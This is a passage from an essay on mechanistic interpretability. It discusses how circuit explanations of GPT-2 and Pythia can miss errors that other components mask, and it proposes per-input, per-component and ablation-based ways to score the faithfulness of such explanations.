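Some of the added heads carry information about the object, and this information misdirects the S-inhibition heads. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads carried for an object such as "a bone" with what they would carry for "a snack", the enlarged circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Separately, five heads in the first layer caused the name movers to retrieve the right name less and a negative name mover to retrieve it more. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

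The evidence has limits, some of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The repair concerns a single circuit, so the same mechanisms may not explain errors in other circuits or tasks. They also did not try every possible remedy. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 they had originally allowed. They consider reproducing the model's errors a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation of its behaviour.

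The test compares only answers, so a circuit could pass it without matching any of the network's steps. The test belongs to the first standard, with mistakes included in the behaviour to be explained.

### From visible errors to masked ones

All these errors were visible. The study would count any prompt with a masked error as correctly answered, and on correctly answered prompts the four circuits agree with the network at least 97.3% of the time.

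Suppose an object word disturbs the name movers on two prompts. Other heads outweigh the disturbance on the first prompt, and the network answers "Mary", but they fail to on the second, and it answers "John". A circuit without the heads that carry the disturbance answers "Mary" both times. It is therefore counted as agreeing with the network on the first prompt and disagreeing on the second, although it omits the same heads on both.

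Matching the network's right answers therefore does not show that a circuit includes everything that influenced them. The omitted heads probably affect some prompts that the network gets right, but the study does not measure how often, or whether the effect is ever large enough to count as a component's error. The published circuit misses 85% of visible errors, but we cannot assume that it misses the same share of masked ones, because visible errors occur only where any compensation was too weak and so are not a representative sample.

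Adding the omitted heads made the circuit lose the right name on 106 prompts that the full network still answered correctly. These prompts are a promising place to look for masked errors, because the full network may contain compensators that the enlarged circuit lacks. Alternatively, the averages that stand in for the remaining heads may have distorted the computation. Researchers could restore more heads on these prompts and check whether any of them counteract the effect of the added ones.

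### When the compensator does not respond

A masked error can become a system failure on inputs where the component that compensates for it is inactive. Suppose that case 3 of the sameness detector sometimes receives a weak signal of 0.9 instead of 1. Each gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are below 0.5, and each AND unit outputs 1 only if its inputs add up to at least 1.9. On (1,1), the gate outputs 0 and the AND unit outputs 1, as before. On (0.9,0.9), the gate still outputs 0, but the inputs add up to 1.8, so the AND unit also outputs 0 and gate C receives 0 for a matching pair. The circuit therefore gives the wrong answer on (0.9,0.9,0,0).

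Someone told only that "the circuit detects sameness in each pair" would expect it to be right. If they also knew that the gate never responds to a pair of ones, they would see that the circuit's answer for that pair depends entirely on the AND unit, and they could check when that unit responds.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. In its test, an observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question, once with the explanation and once without. The paper is about language models' explanations of their own answers, but the test also applies here. An explanation that omits the gate's limitation and the AND unit would make the observer's predictions worse on weak signals.

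Something similar could happen in a trained model. On about a fifth of the prompts about two names, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model depended on a single suppressing head for the right answer. An explanation that left out either that head or the push it opposes would not predict failures on prompts where the head stays inactive.

A defender of the first standard can reply that the explanation was never meant to cover such inputs. An account of how a bridge carries traffic need not cover what happens when its steel melts. Likewise, an explanation is faithful relative to a set of inputs. If the AND units always respond on those inputs, omitting the units from the explanation causes no wrong predictions about them.

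This reply is correct about the answers, but researchers must then state which inputs they mean and have reason to think the compensator responds to all of them. Such a reason is hard to find when nobody has identified the compensator. The stated range may also already include failures. The errors that Zhang and colleagues studied came from the same 15 kinds of sentence as the right answers, so the published circuit made wrong predictions on ordinary prompts.

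The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to change the network. An engineer who believed the gates alone detected sameness might delete the AND units as unnecessary, which would bring back the six wrong answers of case 1.

### Ways to score compensated errors

The simplest improvement is to report results for each input instead of only an average. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate figures for prompts the network gets right and wrong, at several circuit sizes. This requires enough wrong answers to measure, so they left out two tasks on which the network made only seven and five errors. Agreement on errors is undefined for a network that is always right, such as the one in case 3. Wu and colleagues also warn that a match on a single input may be a coincidence. Reporting each input separately doesn't require assuming what each part is for, but it still misses an error and a correction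 that cancel on the same input.

Checking each part can detect such a pair. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, require an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each component it explains does. In simplified notation, the condition for every such component f is

d(f, f′) ≤ ε

where f′ is the component as reconstructed from the explanation, d measures the distance between the two, and ε is the tolerance. For a gate in case 1, d could be the share of pairs on which the gate and its description give different outputs. The distance is then 0 if one describes the gate as a NOR gate and 0.25 if one describes it as a sameness gate.

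The drawback is that researchers have to describe every part. If they can leave parts out, a circuit that contains only A passes even though nobody has checked B and C. One remedy is to treat leaving out a part as a claim that it contributes nothing.

A mismatch between a part's behavior and its description doesn't show which of the two is wrong. On the view that a part's function is what it contributes to the system's actual capacities, researchers should correct the description. If training or people's purposes gave the gate the job of signalling sameness, they can say it fails at that job on (1,1). The score should therefore test only an explanation's claims about what a part *does*, and claims about what it *should* do need separate evidence.

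Researchers could also give separate credit for identifying compensators. Suppose again that A, B and C contribute +3, −2 and +2 to the logit difference. The table shows how that difference changes when a researcher sets B, C or both to zero.

| Parts removed | C's contribution is independent of B | C computes its +2 from B's output |
|---|---|---|
| B | +2 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −2 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |

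An explanation that includes only A predicts no change in any row, so it fails in both columns. The test also shows whether C responds to B. It takes a lot of compute, though, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and several heads may share the compensation.

Crediting an explanation for calling C a compensator would presuppose that B made an error. On a role-function view, B and C may just be making opposing contributions. On an etiological view, researchers would need evidence about training to establish B's job. Such credit could also reward a false account of two parts that share a job, like heads G and H, which each handle a different word order. It is safer to give credit for predicting the changes in the table and none for the labels.

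All of these scores need a stated tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues let whoever wants the explanation choose the tolerance, the distance measure and the inputs. With only ordinary inputs, the score tests whether the descriptions fit what normally happens. Including interventions also tests whether the descriptions get the causes right.

Gauderis and colleagues add that descriptions that fit every component also recover the behaviour of the whole. This is true when the fit is perfect, but descriptions that fit each part within some tolerance may not predict the output within the same tolerance. In case 1, the sameness description is exactly right about gate C and wrong about each of the other gates on 25% of pairs, yet it predicts the wrong answer on six of the 16 inputs, or 37.5%. Small deviations can also add up. If a description is off by 0.1 at each of 12 layers, its prediction of the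 logit difference can be off by 1.2. An explanation therefore needs separate tolerances for its parts and for the whole.

Averages can also hide rare errors. A description that is wrong about a head on one prompt in 1,000 would pass with any tolerance of 0.1% or more. A limit on the largest deviation would catch this, but it might also reject a useful description because of one odd prompt. The choice is easiest if functions come from people's purposes, because the purpose then determines an acceptable failure rate, which may be higher for a writing aid than for a medical system. But that rate applies only to the system's answers, and researchers still have to decide how much deviation to allow in each part.
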